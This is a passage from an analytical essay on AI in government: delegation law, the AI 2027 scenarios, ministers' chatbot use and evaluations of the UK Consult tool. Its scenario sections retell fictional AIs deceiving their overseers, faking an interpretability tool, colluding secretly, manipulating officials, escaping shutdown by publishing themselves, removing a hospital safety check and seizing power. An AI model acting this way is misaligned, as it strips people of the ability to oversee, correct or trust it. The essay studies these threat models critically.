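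But Article 22 has exceptions, and one lets a country authorise automated decisions by law if the law includes suitable safeguards. Germany, for example, allows fully automated administrative decisions where legislation permits them and the case leaves no room for discretion. Britain loosened its own version of the rule in 2025. Parliaments can weaken this protection, and they are most likely to do so when there is a long backlog of cases.

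The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including many of those that governments use in welfare, policing, migration and the courts. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, overrule it and stop it. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but a law that came into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). On the timetable in AI 2027, the duties would take effect almost too late to matter. The Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, where competition between states creates the most pressure to delegate.

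Courts can stop a system that is already running. In 2020 a court in The Hague halted SyRI, which the Dutch government used to combine personal data and flag possible welfare fraud, because the law authorizing it did not sufficiently protect privacy. But before a court can act, someone has to know about the system, find a lawyer and wait, often for years.

Unions can help workers challenge automated decisions in court. In Houston, the school district judged its teachers partly by scores from a private company's secret statistical formula. The teachers' union sued, and in 2017 a judge allowed part of the case to proceed because teachers had no way to check their scores. The district then agreed not to dismiss anyone on the basis of scores that couldn't be verified. Unions will find it harder to resist the kind of automation that Ilves describes, in which a department doesn't replace people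 who retire. There are no dismissals to fight, and each year the union has fewer members who could strike.

Fear of blame may slow governments down more than any law. Ilves says people in government tend to see risks more clearly than benefits. If an official automates 10,000 decisions and ten are wrong, the newspapers may report only those ten, and she gets no bonus for the other 9,990. But the same fear could later encourage delegation. Once most departments follow the AI's recommendation, an official who overrules it and is wrong will have more to explain than one who followed it.

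These constraints mainly limit AI that decides or acts alone. They do much less to limit AI that advises ministers or drafts laws, which is nearly enough for relative disempowerment. They are also weaker outside democracies. The United Arab Emirates, which has announced a programme to move much of its government's work to AI agents, has no independent unions or competitive national elections to slow the programme down.

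### An overbearing state and an incapable one

Bullock and colleagues argue that more brakes on delegation are not always better. They start from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where state and society are about equally strong. Outside the corridor is either a despotic Leviathan (Thomas Hobbes's name for the state), which overpowers its people, or an absent Leviathan, which is too weak to keep order, provide services or protect anyone's rights. AGI could push a country out of the corridor in either direction.

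AI could make the state overbearing by making surveillance and enforcement cheap. Many laws are tolerable only because officials don't enforce them fully. Bullock and colleagues give the example of Tesla's driving software, which learned from human drivers to roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. The American road safety regulator had Tesla recall the software in 2022, although police officers routinely let people do the same. If AI could watch every junction, every driver would be held to the same standard as the software.

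The state could also lose its ability to govern if citizens, companies and criminals adopt AI faster than it does. They could use AI to hide money, invent identities or generate more activity than regulators can follow. Agentic flooding is a mild version of this problem. Bullock warns in *Future-Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI* that moving too slowly lets bad actors outmaneuver the government, while moving too fast with too few safeguards invites surveillance and other abuses.

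This usefully corrects the idea that keeping AI out of government is the safe choice. But the image of a corridor suggests that a state moving away from one wall must be getting closer to the other, when a state could face both dangers at once. It might watch its citizens constantly and still be unable to regulate the company that supplies its AI. Surveillance may also be harder to undo than slow adoption, because a government can use an effective surveillance system against the people who would dismantle it. A government that adopts AI too slowly can usually buy it later, unless it has collapsed or lost a war in the meantime, so the argument that governments are already adopting too slowly depends heavily on how likely collapse or defeat is.

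Bullock and colleagues recommend using a mixture of AI and human officials, adopting technology that protects privacy, and running more local experiments. In their account of how a policy analyst's job might change, several AI agents gather the evidence, check the law and reconcile their findings, and a human administrator approves or rejects the final recommendation. If the administrator nearly always approves, the mixture offers much less protection than it appears to.

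## How AI 2027 takes the US government from advice to obedience

In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed scenario of this kind, the American government also loses control through administrators who approve nearly everything an AI recommends. *AI 2027* dates almost every step by which the government comes to depend on the systems of OpenBrain, a fictional AI company. The dates should be read as approximate. In November 2025 the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario, added a note to the online version explaining that 2027 had been its most likely single year for AGI and that its median estimates were somewhat later.

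### Six votes to four

In AI 2027, the Department of Defense buys more of OpenBrain's help with hacking, data analysis and research in late 2026, but its procurement process slows it down. In January 2027 only a few dozen officials know what the company's newest model can do. When someone suggests nationalising OpenBrain in February, the President defers to his advisers, tech industry leaders who oppose the idea. People have flattered and later betrayed him, and by August he worries that the AIs are doing the same. He also wonders whether the armed forces can safely connect them to their command networks. OpenBrain wrongly assures him that its systems are fully obedient, and he relies on its word.

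In October somebody leaks a memo in which OpenBrain researchers warn that its latest model, Agent-4, may be working against the company. Congress issues subpoenas. The White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and several government employees, and considers replacing the chief executive with someone it trusts, but drops that idea when employees protest. The worried researchers ask the committee to stop using Agent-4. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is only two months behind. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4; two changed votes would have led to the scenario's other ending.

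### From good advice to a charade

Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests instead of OpenBrain's. In November Agent-5 wins the committee's trust by controlling what its members hear. It has access to the company's emails and messages, so it can predict what evidence would alarm them, and it makes sure that none appears. It also builds a fake tool for reading the thoughts of AI systems, which gives correct answers in every test but reports dangerous thoughts as harmless. The committee gives Agent-5 more freedom, including permission to lobby the government. Meanwhile China offers large concessions in return for a pause, and most Americans want their government to negotiate. OpenBrain's leaders tell the President he shouldn't stop while he is winning, and he agrees.

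In December the most powerful members of Congress, Cabinet-level officials and military leaders get direct access to Agent-5. It works like the best employee they have ever had, but a hundred times faster, and almost all of them talk to it for hours every day. The few who refuse lose out to rivals who use it. The users soon depend on Agent-5 so much that losing it would feel like losing a laptop and a best friend at once. Agent-5 uses this position carefully, slanting its advice and arranging favours. For example, it tells one politician that a certain senator might support her plans if she helped with his. It hardly ever breaks a rule, because people could probably still switch it off.

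By mid-2028 Agent-5 still needs permission for high-level decisions, and the authorities almost always give it. Agent-5 persuades American commanders that China is building terrifying weapons, while the Chinese AI, which has secretly agreed to cooperate with Agent-5, tells Beijing the same about America. The American commanders so fear falling behind that they overcome their discomfort about taking people out of the loop. Both countries also create special economic zones, where AI plans production and the government waives its usual rules. By the end of the year, these zones produce a million robots a month.

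In the scenario, the AIs negotiate a peace between the United States and China in 2029. Each country replaces its AI with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which secretly serves the AIs that designed it. Leaders pretend to lead, and most people live on a luxurious basic income. In 2030 Consensus-1 asks for permission to build on land where people live, and gets it. A few months later it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

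In AI 2027, Agent-5 advises the US government in December 2027, and by the middle of 2028 it makes decisions, subject to human approval. This happens without any law or order putting it in charge, as officials agree with it more and more often. In the economic zones and parts of the armed forces, it acts with little human approval, and by then the people who could object get most of their information from it. Kokotajlo and colleagues think December 2027 was probably the last month when people had a plausible chance of keeping control, well before most of the visible changes.

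### Would a typical lobbyist be enough?

Kokotajlo and colleagues write in an appendix that the story would make sense even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics and charisma as a typical corporate lobbyist, because important people already believe they can trust it and it gives better and faster advice than anybody else.

This claim is mostly right about charm. Any competent lobbyist can carry an offer from one senator to another, and in the scenario human executives talk the President out of negotiating. Frightening a country about its rival's weapons doesn't require exceptional intelligence either. Around 1960, many American politicians believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles when it was behind.

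But officials can check what a lobbyist tells them against their own staff, other lobbyists and, on foreign weapons, intelligence agencies. Agent-5 advises both the senator and his opponents, helped design the system that monitors it, and analyses military intelligence. No lobbyist could build the fake mind-reading tool, and without it the committee might well have discovered what Agent-5 really was. So the scenario doesn't require superhuman charm, but it does require an adviser that also controls the means of checking its advice.

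It also needs extraordinary discretion. Suppose a hundred senior officials use Agent-5 for its first six months, and each has a 1% chance in any month of catching it in a lie that she can prove. If these chances are independent, the probability that nobody catches it is 0.99<sup>600</sup>, or about 0.2%. Agent-5 has a better than even chance of escaping detection only if each official's monthly chance is roughly 0.1% or lower. These figures are invented, and Agent-5 improves its odds by lying as little as it can. But it would still have to be more careful than typical lobbyists, some of whom go to prison.

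Agent-5's charm also matters more in the story than the appendix suggests. Even suspicious people tend to soften after long conversations with Agent-5 because it seems so lovable and wise.

### Who governs in the slowdown ending

In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers catch Agent-4 lying, shut it down and build a series of more transparent models called Safer. In November 2027 the President uses the Defense Production Act, which lets him direct private industry for national defence, to close the advanced AI projects of the five companies trailing OpenBrain and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%.

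The President and Congress still formally govern, but the Oversight Committee holds the real power. It now consists of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President. Only the committee can approve changes to the document that sets out the AI's goals and whose orders it puts first. The members distrust each other enough to make everyone's conversations with the AI visible to the whole committee. This is a fairly good safeguard, because the AI is a superhuman strategist and no member can secretly ask it how to get rid of the others. The committee also gives both parties equal access to the AI's campaign advice for the 2028 election. The opposition candidate argues that Congress should control the AI. The Vice President replies that Congress is too slow, and he wins the election easily.

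In AI 2027, the President still chooses the US strategy toward China in February 2028. Safer-3 presents three options, which are to hold back, race for victory or make a deal, and he chooses to race after consulting his advisers. By June, some of the American negotiators at a summit with China wear earpieces, and the AIs on both sides are steering the talks. In July, the American and Chinese AIs make a secret bargain of their own. The American AI, Safer-4, reports all of it to the White House, but the Chinese AI lies to its government.

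By October in the slowdown ending, the American government relies on Safer-4 about as much as it relies on Agent-5 in the race ending. AI 2027 uses almost the same sentences in both endings, changing only the AI's name, to describe how AI in government manages the loss of jobs so well that people are happy to be replaced. The officials are safer with Safer-4 because it is honest with them, but they can't confirm that themselves, since AIs wrote most of the tests it passed.

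The slowdown ending leaves open who controls the state. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect people to realise eventually how much power the committee has and to demand it back. The committee would then have to give up that power or end democracy, and they find both outcomes plausible. They don't recommend this ending, which they describe as their best guess at how humanity might muddle through.

### When the AIs have rivals

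The race ending depends on OpenBrain's lead, which by the start of 2026 no longer looked realistic even to the scenario's publishers. The introduction to the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes several companies competing for the lead, so the new scenario gives OpenBrain two American rivals only a month behind. It also lets Agent-4 fight back when the government tries to shut it down.

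The government does better this time. In mid-2027 a rival company's AI removes a safety check from hospital software to make it run faster, and four patients die. Congress responds by requiring companies to hand over their most advanced models for national security tests. In October, after the memo about Agent-4 leaks, the President orders Agent-4 and a competitor, Elara-3, to test each other. The Department of Energy oversees the tests, but the AIs do the actual testing, and Agent-4 obscures the results enough that human scientists can't be certain whether it is misaligned. They judge that it more likely than not is, and the President orders OpenBrain to shut it down.

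But Agent-4 has already let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, and in November it publishes itself on the internet. It then writes to the leaders of several dozen countries, telling them that America shut it down because it refused to serve American dominance, and offering to help them catch up. More than a dozen governments, including those of India, Brazil and Russia, start using it for low-stakes tasks. As the threat of war grows, many of them put it in charge of aiming drones and missiles. So the move from advice to obedience still happens, but in countries that can't build a competing AI and fear being left behind.

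Agent-4 and its Chinese ally put their chances of a successful takeover at only 10%, so they bargain with Elara-3 instead of attempting one. Humans keep Earth and a quarter of space, and the two misaligned AIs get the rest. The American government is tempted to ignore the AIs' threats, but Elara-3 persuades it to negotiate. Even the best-informed officials in the story therefore act on an AI's advice about their most important decision.

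*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* gives American officials a second AI to ask, but it also makes alignment slightly easier and the government somewhat more competent. Either of those other changes would help the government, so the comparison with AI 2027 can't show that competition between companies saves it. The comparison does show that the scenario's own publishers found it hard to keep the original plot once officials had a second AI.

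### What the story cannot do without

| Assumption | What it does in the race ending | Could the story about government work without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly everyone at the top uses the AI | Leaves no powerful group with independent advice | No |
| One AI dominates, or the leading AIs cooperate | Spares officials from hearing conflicting advice | No |
| The AI hides its goals | Keeps the committee from shutting it down | Not if the AI is to take over, but officials come to depend on an honest AI too |
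| Rivalry with China | Decides the October vote and brings AI into the armed forces | Perhaps, if another emergency did the same work |
| Secrecy about new models | Keeps Congress and foreign allies in the dark until October 2027 | Probably: the secret gets out, and the committee votes to continue anyway |

Secrecy may matter more than the last row suggests. If Congress had known in January what a few dozen officials knew, it would have had nine more months to act before the vote.

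The assumption about a single dominant AI is the easiest to attack. The government can buy AI from competing companies, and a competitor that suspected Agent-5 would have good reason to tell a senator. Congress controls the budget, and judges can block the President. Yet in the race ending, Congress does almost nothing after its October subpoenas except talk to Agent-5. The courts don't appear at all, and neither does the presidential election of November 2028, in which a losing candidate would have good reason to campaign against the AI. In the slowdown ending, according to a footnote, the President can take over the other companies' computing power partly because their leaders agree not to sue. Courts can act quickly when somebody does sue. President Truman seized the country's steel mills on 8 April 1952, and the Supreme Court ruled against him on 2 June.

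The best reply is that for a long time nobody would have grounds to sue. An official who takes bad advice breaks no law. A judge can demand reasons for a decision, but Agent-5 would write excellent ones. In the scenario, competitors try to stop OpenBrain by calling for regulation in July 2027, but the President is already on the company's side. Congress tends to give presidents more power when it is frightened. It authorised the use of force three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that authorisation was still in effect twenty years later.

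This reply works better for December 2027, when officials are only taking advice, than for 2028. Waiving regulations across whole industrial zones and paying for a robot army would require legislation and money, and opponents could challenge each in court. The race ending fits all of this into about a year by assuming that nearly everybody is either convinced or content. That is possible if Agent-5 is as capable as Kokotajlo and colleagues suppose, but the comparison to a typical lobbyist would then no longer hold.

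### The proposal to wait until 2040

In July 2026 the same group published a different kind of scenario. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a recommendation instead of a prediction, and its authors call it "Plan A". In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at every mental task, from 2030 to 2040. An 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, sets out four principles:

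- ban the rapid automation of AI research, to buy time
- publish what happens in the data centres that train the most advanced models
- let several companies in several countries reach similar levels of capability
- make the progress reversible, so that if the deal breaks down, new computing power built under it gets destroyed, for example by switches that the rival country controls

These principles address most of the assumptions in the table. Publication would end the secrecy and make hidden goals easier to detect, several comparable AIs would give officials a second opinion, and a verified deal would ease the rivalry that decides the October vote. Governments may not agree to such a deal, but Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that it is still worth recommending what would be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen.

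None of the four principles limits how much officials rely on AI, and a slower timetable would not remove their reasons to. According to 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo thinks that even under Plan A the economy could double every year. A finance ministry in such an economy would face a decade's worth of decisions every few months, and its officials would probably ask several AIs for help with nearly all of them, though they would at least notice when the AIs disagreed.

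## Ministers and officials who use chatbots for advice, drafting and consultations

In the scenario AI 2027, nearly everyone at the top of the American government talks to an AI for hours a day. Real politicians have also begun to ask chatbots for advice, and civil servants use AI to write drafts and sort letters from the public. The known cases are much less extreme than the scenario. They are hard to study because outsiders usually learn of a chatbot conversation only if the politician mentions it or somebody obtains the record.

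### Advice for ministers

Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens Industri in August 2025 that he quite often used AI tools such as ChatGPT, if only for a second opinion. *AI in government?* (Thanh Danh, 2025) quotes him as asking what others have done and whether his government should think the complete opposite. The second question is a good one to put to a chatbot because it invites objections that his staff may be too polite to raise. But the only evidence is his own description, which doesn't show which decisions he asked about or whether an answer ever changed one.

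The evidence is better for Peter Kyle, who was Britain's technology secretary when New Scientist requested his ChatGPT conversations under freedom-of-information law. Willison (2025) notes in *Tips on prompting ChatGPT for UK technology secretary Peter Kyle* that the magazine believed this was the first test anywhere of whether such laws cover chatbots. Kyle's ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), refused one request because separating his official conversations from the rest of the file would have cost too much. But DSIT suggested a narrower wording, and a request in that wording succeeded.

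DSIT's *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) contains seven questions. Kyle asked twice which podcasts he should appear on, twice what "digital inclusion" means, and twice for simple explanations of antimatter and quantum physics. His only policy question was why small and medium-sized British businesses were so slow to adopt AI. ChatGPT gave ten reasons, including cost, a shortage of skills and ignorance of government schemes, and suggested remedies such as grants and training, all without citing evidence.

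Kyle's question assumed that businesses should be adopting AI faster, and so did the answer. It treated doubts about whether AI pays as an obstacle to overcome, though they may be correct for some small firms. A minister who asks leading questions can get his own opinion back. DSIT released no record of what Kyle did with the answers, so their effect on policy is unknown. DSIT said its other ministers had not used ChatGPT in an official capacity.

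Officials' use of AI probably matters more, because ministers base their decisions on what officials write for them. At its peak, 5,330 British officials used Redbox, a government chatbot that could summarise long documents and draft briefing notes. Departments told New Scientist that they did not keep the prompts, which surprised Jon Baines, a data protection specialist (Mishcon de Reya, *UK Government use of AI*, 2025). The business department published its evaluation of a Redbox trial eighteen months after the trial ended (DBT, 2026). By then the government had stopped developing Redbox because software such as Microsoft Copilot did much the same job.

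The United Arab Emirates wants to make AI advice an official part of government. The National reports that AI advisers are to help ministers make better and faster decisions, but does not say what they will advise on or whether ministers will have to consult them. The Executive Council of Abu Dhabi, the largest emirate, first used an AI meeting platform in September 2026. According to the state news agency WAM (2026), the platform analysed proposals and documents before meetings and prepared summaries, some in real time. WAM mentions no proposal that the council changed or rejected as a result.

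Summaries can matter a lot when there is too much to read. Suppose a council of six has forty proposals on its agenda, and each member has time to read four randomly chosen proposals in full. The chance that nobody reads a given proposal is 0.9<sup>6</sup>, or 53%, so for about half the agenda the council knows only what the summaries contain. Human officials have always written such summaries and sometimes slanted them. But a council member can ask an official what she left out, and officials from rival departments tend to leave out different things.

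### Drafting laws and repealing rules

Parliaments have mostly used AI to read and explain legislation rather than to write it. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, gives examples from Italy and Brazil. The Italian Senate uses AI to group similar amendments and flag possible filibusters, so that staff can compare proposals faster. It has good reason to, since in 2015 one senator used a computer program to generate about 82 million amendments to a single reform. Italy's lower house has backed a system that summarises committee amendments and checks bills against drafting standards. Brazil's lower house has software that classifies legislative material, and it is adding an internal chatbot and making it easier for staff to use outside models such as Claude and GPT.

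In 2025 the office that drafts New Zealand's laws tested AI on first drafts of explanatory notes, which set out in plain language what each clause of a bill does. The notes have no legal force, but a busy member of parliament may well read the note instead of the clause. A mistake in the note could win votes for a law that does something different from what the note describes. The office itself was worried about relying too much on AI.

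A case in Estonia is a good argument for using AI in lawmaking. A member of the public built an AI tool to find mistakes in legislation, and it found a flaw that let online casinos avoid about €2 million a month in tax. Prime Minister Kristen Michal, who regularly uses AI, has encouraged parliament to consider checking bills this way. The tool gave people more control over the law by showing them what the text did. It also helped that the tool belonged to a citizen, who had no reason to keep the government's mistake quiet.

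In the United States, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Elon Musk had unofficially led, introduced an "AI Deregulation Decision Tool" meant to help eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argued in *AI in Government* (Schneier on Security, September 2025) that the tool could not be objective, because the people behind it wanted deregulation from the start. They also found few successful examples of automation in DOGE's work up to then.

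Checking 100,000 proposed repeals at one working day each would take 450 lawyers about a year. The federal government could manage that if it wanted to. Ten lawyers working for a year would have about ten minutes for each rule, and would in effect be approving the tool's verdicts in bulk.

American law makes it harder to use AI to repeal rules. An agency usually has to publish its proposal, consider the public's comments and give reasons that will stand up in court. In 1983, for example, the Supreme Court ruled that the Reagan administration had not properly justified scrapping a car-safety requirement. But AI can also write the reasons and sort the comments.

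PYMNTS, a trade publication, credits AI in Virginia with scanning regulatory documents, cutting permit processing times by nearly 80% and finding more than $1.4 billion in annual savings. AI could plausibly have done the scanning, but the faster permits and the savings are harder to credit to AI alone, because scanning rules doesn't speed up permits until people repeal some of the rules or reorganise the office. PYMNTS also reports that Boston's chief information officer uses an AI agent to analyse city data and inform policymaking.

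### How Consult sorts letters from the public

The best evidence about AI in policymaking comes from Consult, a tool for analysing public consultations. The Incubator for AI, a team within the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), built it. The government runs 500 or 600 consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Officials or outside firms read the responses, list the common themes and count how many people raised each one. This takes months and can cost up to £100,000 per consultation.

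To see how it works, imagine that a town proposes to switch off its street lights between midnight and five in the morning, and 10,000 people write in. DSIT's *Consult* sets out the steps that the language model carries out, and later versions added a point at which officials approve the themes:

1. The model adds background to the question so that it makes sense by itself. "Do you agree with the proposal?" becomes a question about street lights, hours and electricity bills.
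2. It labels each response as for or against.
3. It divides the responses into batches, using those labels, and lists the topics in each batch.
4. It merges similar topics from all the batches into a much shorter list.
5. It rewrites the topics in neutral language, so that "dark streets are dangerous" might become "public safety".
6. Officials read the list and add, merge, reword or delete themes.
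7. The model goes back to every response, assigns it to one or more themes, or to none, and gives a reason.
8. Officials check the assignments, and a dashboard displays how often each theme came up.

One of the 10,000 letters comes from a retired electrician. He writes that the lights on Mill Lane share a power supply with the pump that keeps the underpass dry, so switching the lights off on a wet night would flood the underpass. If he is right, the town can't carry out the plan as written.

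The model may well list "flooding in the underpass" as a topic in step 3. But if there are 100 batches with twelve topics each, step 4 has to reduce 1,200 topics to perhaps fifteen, and it merges flooding with falls and muggings. In step 7 the model assigns the letter to "public safety", which raises the dashboard's count of people who mentioned that topic from 3,000 to 3,001.

The usual measures show no problem. An official who checks the letter will agree that it is about public safety, so Consult is scored as correct. If officials read a random 5% of the letters, they have a 5% chance of seeing this one. Even if four people had written about the pump, the chance of seeing at least one of their letters would be only about 19%.

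Sorting by hand has much the same weakness, since a tired official with fifteen boxes on her form would also tick "public safety" and move on. But she would have read the letter, and she might mention the pump to a colleague. The bigger problem is that counting themes treats a consultation as an opinion poll of whoever chose to write in. Officials could instead ask the model to list every factual claim that would make the plan unworkable if true, however few people made it. The model would probably find the electrician's letter more reliably than people do, at very little extra cost.

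### How often Consult agrees with people

The main measure in Consult's evaluations is the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. Suppose an official assigns a response to "public safety" and "cost", and Consult assigns it only to "public safety". Everything Consult chose was right, so its precision is 1, but it found only half of what the official chose, so its recall is 0.5. The F1 score combines the two as 2 / (1/precision + 1/recall), which here is 2/3. The evaluations average this score over all responses.

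In an early test, two policy advisers each sorted 200 responses to each of three questions by theme, and a senior adviser supplied the correct answers. The advisers matched her answers 70% to 73% of the time, and Consult did so 62% of the time. The two advisers agreed with each other only 62% of the time. Consult took three minutes instead of six hours and cost one four-hundredth as much.

Larger evaluations followed in 2025. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) covered a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures such as fillers. Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covered Pathways to Work, a plan to reform disability benefits, and used 125 reviewers. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* gives the results for the Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the water industry.

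| Consultation | Responses | F1, Consult and a reviewer | F1, two people | Cost or checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures, Scotland | About 2,000 received | 0.76 | 0.81, in an earlier evaluation | Median of 23 seconds per answer |
| Water Commission | Over 50,000 sorted | 0.79 and 0.82, with two groups | 0.74 | £240 and 22 hours of checking |
| Pathways to Work | 87,738 answers reviewed | 0.816 | 0.710 | Median of 19 seconds per answer |

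Reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 60% of answers in the Scottish evaluation and 73% in the one on disability benefits. Nineteen seconds may have been enough for a real check, because most of the answers were short. At four words a second, a 40-word answer takes ten seconds to read, which leaves nine seconds to look at the boxes.

These are good results, and Consult may well sort letters about as consistently as people do, but several features of the evaluations favoured it. Reviewers in the Scottish and disability-benefit evaluations saw Consult's answer before giving their own, and people tend to accept an answer they have already been shown. The headline comparison for Pathways to Work also combines figures from two different phases. Incubator for AI measured how well two people agreed in the first phase and how well Consult agreed with a reviewer in the second, after policy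 experts had given more feedback on the themes.

That gap between the phases may have mattered a lot. A campaign website had sent in its own batch of responses, and in the first phase Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against the two reviewers, who scored about 0.48 against each other. In the second phase Consult scored about 0.86. The themes may have become clearer, or the later reviewers may have been more willing to accept what they saw. Having two people review the same answers in the second phase would have helped to show which.

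The government's preferred figure for the Water Commission is that Consult agreed with one or both groups of experts almost 83% of the time, while the two groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. That comparison favours Consult, because it could match either group, while each group could match only the other. Consult could match both groups only in the 55% of cases where they agreed, so its average agreement with a single group can't have been above (83 + 55) / 2, or 69%. The F1 scores in the table are a fairer comparison, and Consult still does better on them.

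Makinson and colleagues also argue that small errors don't matter if the ranking of themes stays the same, because in their view the ranking is the main driver of policy recommendations. In the Scottish question they use as an illustration, the top three themes are the same in both rankings, but the first two change places. Consult counted 318 mentions of its most common theme and 277 of its second. After the reviewers' corrections, the second theme led by 329 to 250, so a minister who used Consult's ranking to address the public's most common concern would have addressed the second most common instead.

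Something like the loss of the electrician's letter also happened in the Scottish evaluation. Reviewers used the label "Other", for points that no theme covered, 793 times, and Consult used it 47 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added the label, they replaced one that meant the person had given no reason. Some of the additions were mistakes or a way to mark a negative comment. But the reviewers later said that most of the missing themes had been on Consult's original long list, before it merged them into a shorter one.

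In the evaluation on disability benefits, Consult had no such label. Reviewers put 4.5% of answers under "None of the above", or about 3,200 of the 70,738 answers in the second phase. The evaluators reasonably took this as reassurance that the list was not missing a common theme. They also left themes with fewer than 5% of the responses out of their ranking test, because they considered that rare themes affect the overall interpretation less. That is reasonable for measuring opinion, but it means the test can't show whether Consult misses a rare objection that ought to stop a plan.

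Britain's transport department built its own tool with Google and the Alan Turing Institute. According to Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias*, several language models vote on whether a response belongs to a theme, and the majority decides. Voting catches more of the common points than a single model would, but fewer of the unusual ones. If three models each independently recognise a familiar point 80% of the time, a majority recognises it about 90% of the time. If each recognises an unusual point 30% of the time, a majority does so about 22% of the time.

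The Turing Institute's December 2025 report found that the transport tool was systematically less accurate for some demographic groups. The Incubator for AI found almost no difference in Consult's accuracy between people with and without disabilities, but it did not compare other groups.

According to Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, in September 2026 the team was testing Consult on a small number of live consultations, could not take on new ones and planned a wider release in 2027. The results on the page were still those from Scotland in March 2025. This is slow for a tool that costs half a penny per response and does about as well as people. One reason may be legal, since British courts expect officials to consider responses conscientiously, and DSIT has acknowledged concerns about whether they do so when AI sorts them.

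### How advice could become decision

| Use of AI | Degree of delegation now | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Kristersson's and Kyle's questions | Advises | They stop asking anyone else |
| AI advisers for UAE ministers (planned) | Advises | Ministers have to justify ignoring the advice |
| Abu Dhabi's meeting summaries | Advises | Members vote without reading the proposals |
| AI in the Italian and Brazilian parliaments, and checks proposed in Estonia | Advises | Software rejects amendments or bills |
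| Virginia's scan and Boston's agent | Advises | Agencies repeal or act on whatever the AI flags |
| Redbox's briefing notes and New Zealand's explanatory notes | Drafts | Officials sign them unedited |
| DOGE's deregulation tool, as planned | Drafts, or decides subject to approval | Officials approve repeals in bulk |
| Consult, on what the policy should be | Advises | Ministers follow the ranking of themes |
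| Consult, on what a letter is about | Decides subject to approval, or acts alone where nobody checks | Officials check fewer letters |

Consult appears twice because the degree depends on the decision. In the water review, experts spent 22 hours checking results, enough to check roughly 4,000 of the 50,000 responses at about 20 seconds each, so software alone probably decided what most of them were about. The team did read stakeholders' responses in full, which protects a water company better than a private individual. The Scottish reviewers checked every answer, but they were keen to check only a share once they trusted the tool more.

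Consult is still far from deciding policy. The consultation on disability benefits closed on 30 June 2025. The next day, ministers dropped the most disputed cut from their bill because many of their own MPs were threatening to vote against it, not because of any ranking of themes. The number of responses raising each theme may come to matter more on dull subjects, where no MP rebels and the official writing the recommendation has little else to go on. Relying on these counts would also reward people who use AI to send in large numbers of responses. Chris Schmitz, the researcher who writes about agentic flooding, told Stokel-Walker that AI could quickly delegitimise public consent, and that a British tool for objecting to planning applications already exists.

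A chatbot's advice would in effect become the decision if the people who sign off on decisions lost their other sources of advice. Kristersson's second opinion is independent only if the first came from somewhere else. If his officials draft a briefing with one chatbot and he then asks the same chatbot whether they are right, he may get the same answer twice and feel reassured. This is a realistic worry in Britain too, because Microsoft has built much of Copilot on models from OpenAI, which also makes ChatGPT.

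Fear of blame could have the same effect, especially if a government's rules reinforced it. If ministers had to explain in writing why they rejected an official AI adviser's recommendation, but not why they accepted it, a busy minister would find it safer to accept. The UAE has not announced such a rule, but it would be worth watching for there and in any other country that gives ministers an AI adviser.

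A government could measure how much AI advice changes its decisions. For a random tenth of briefings, officials would write down their own recommendation before seeing the AI's, and the government would compare how often ministers followed the AI's recommendation in those briefings and in the rest. If ministers followed it much more often in the rest, the AI would be changing decisions. The comparison would require a record of the AI's recommendations, but British departments did not even keep the prompts that officials typed into Redbox.

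## Whether people who approve AI recommendations still decide

In both the slow and the fast scenarios, officials still approve what AI recommends, but their approval becomes a formality. European rules on human oversight rest on the assumption that this won't happen. It could happen because officials trust the system more than it deserves, have no time to check it, or have lost the skill to recognize its errors. Training may correct misplaced trust, but it doesn't help an official who has too many cases to check before a deadline.

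### Trusting the system too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. Two accidents with Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people in 2003. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes them as a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid and continued because standing practice favoured the automatic settings. People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion. In 1988 the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it and shot the airliner down.

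Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc used three experiments, published in 2023, to test for automation bias in Dutch public administration. Participants saw a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 members of the public, people were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. In the second, people also showed selective deference. They were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher was from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert.

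The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither pattern. It took place shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority, relying partly on an algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect the scandal had made the civil servants careful.

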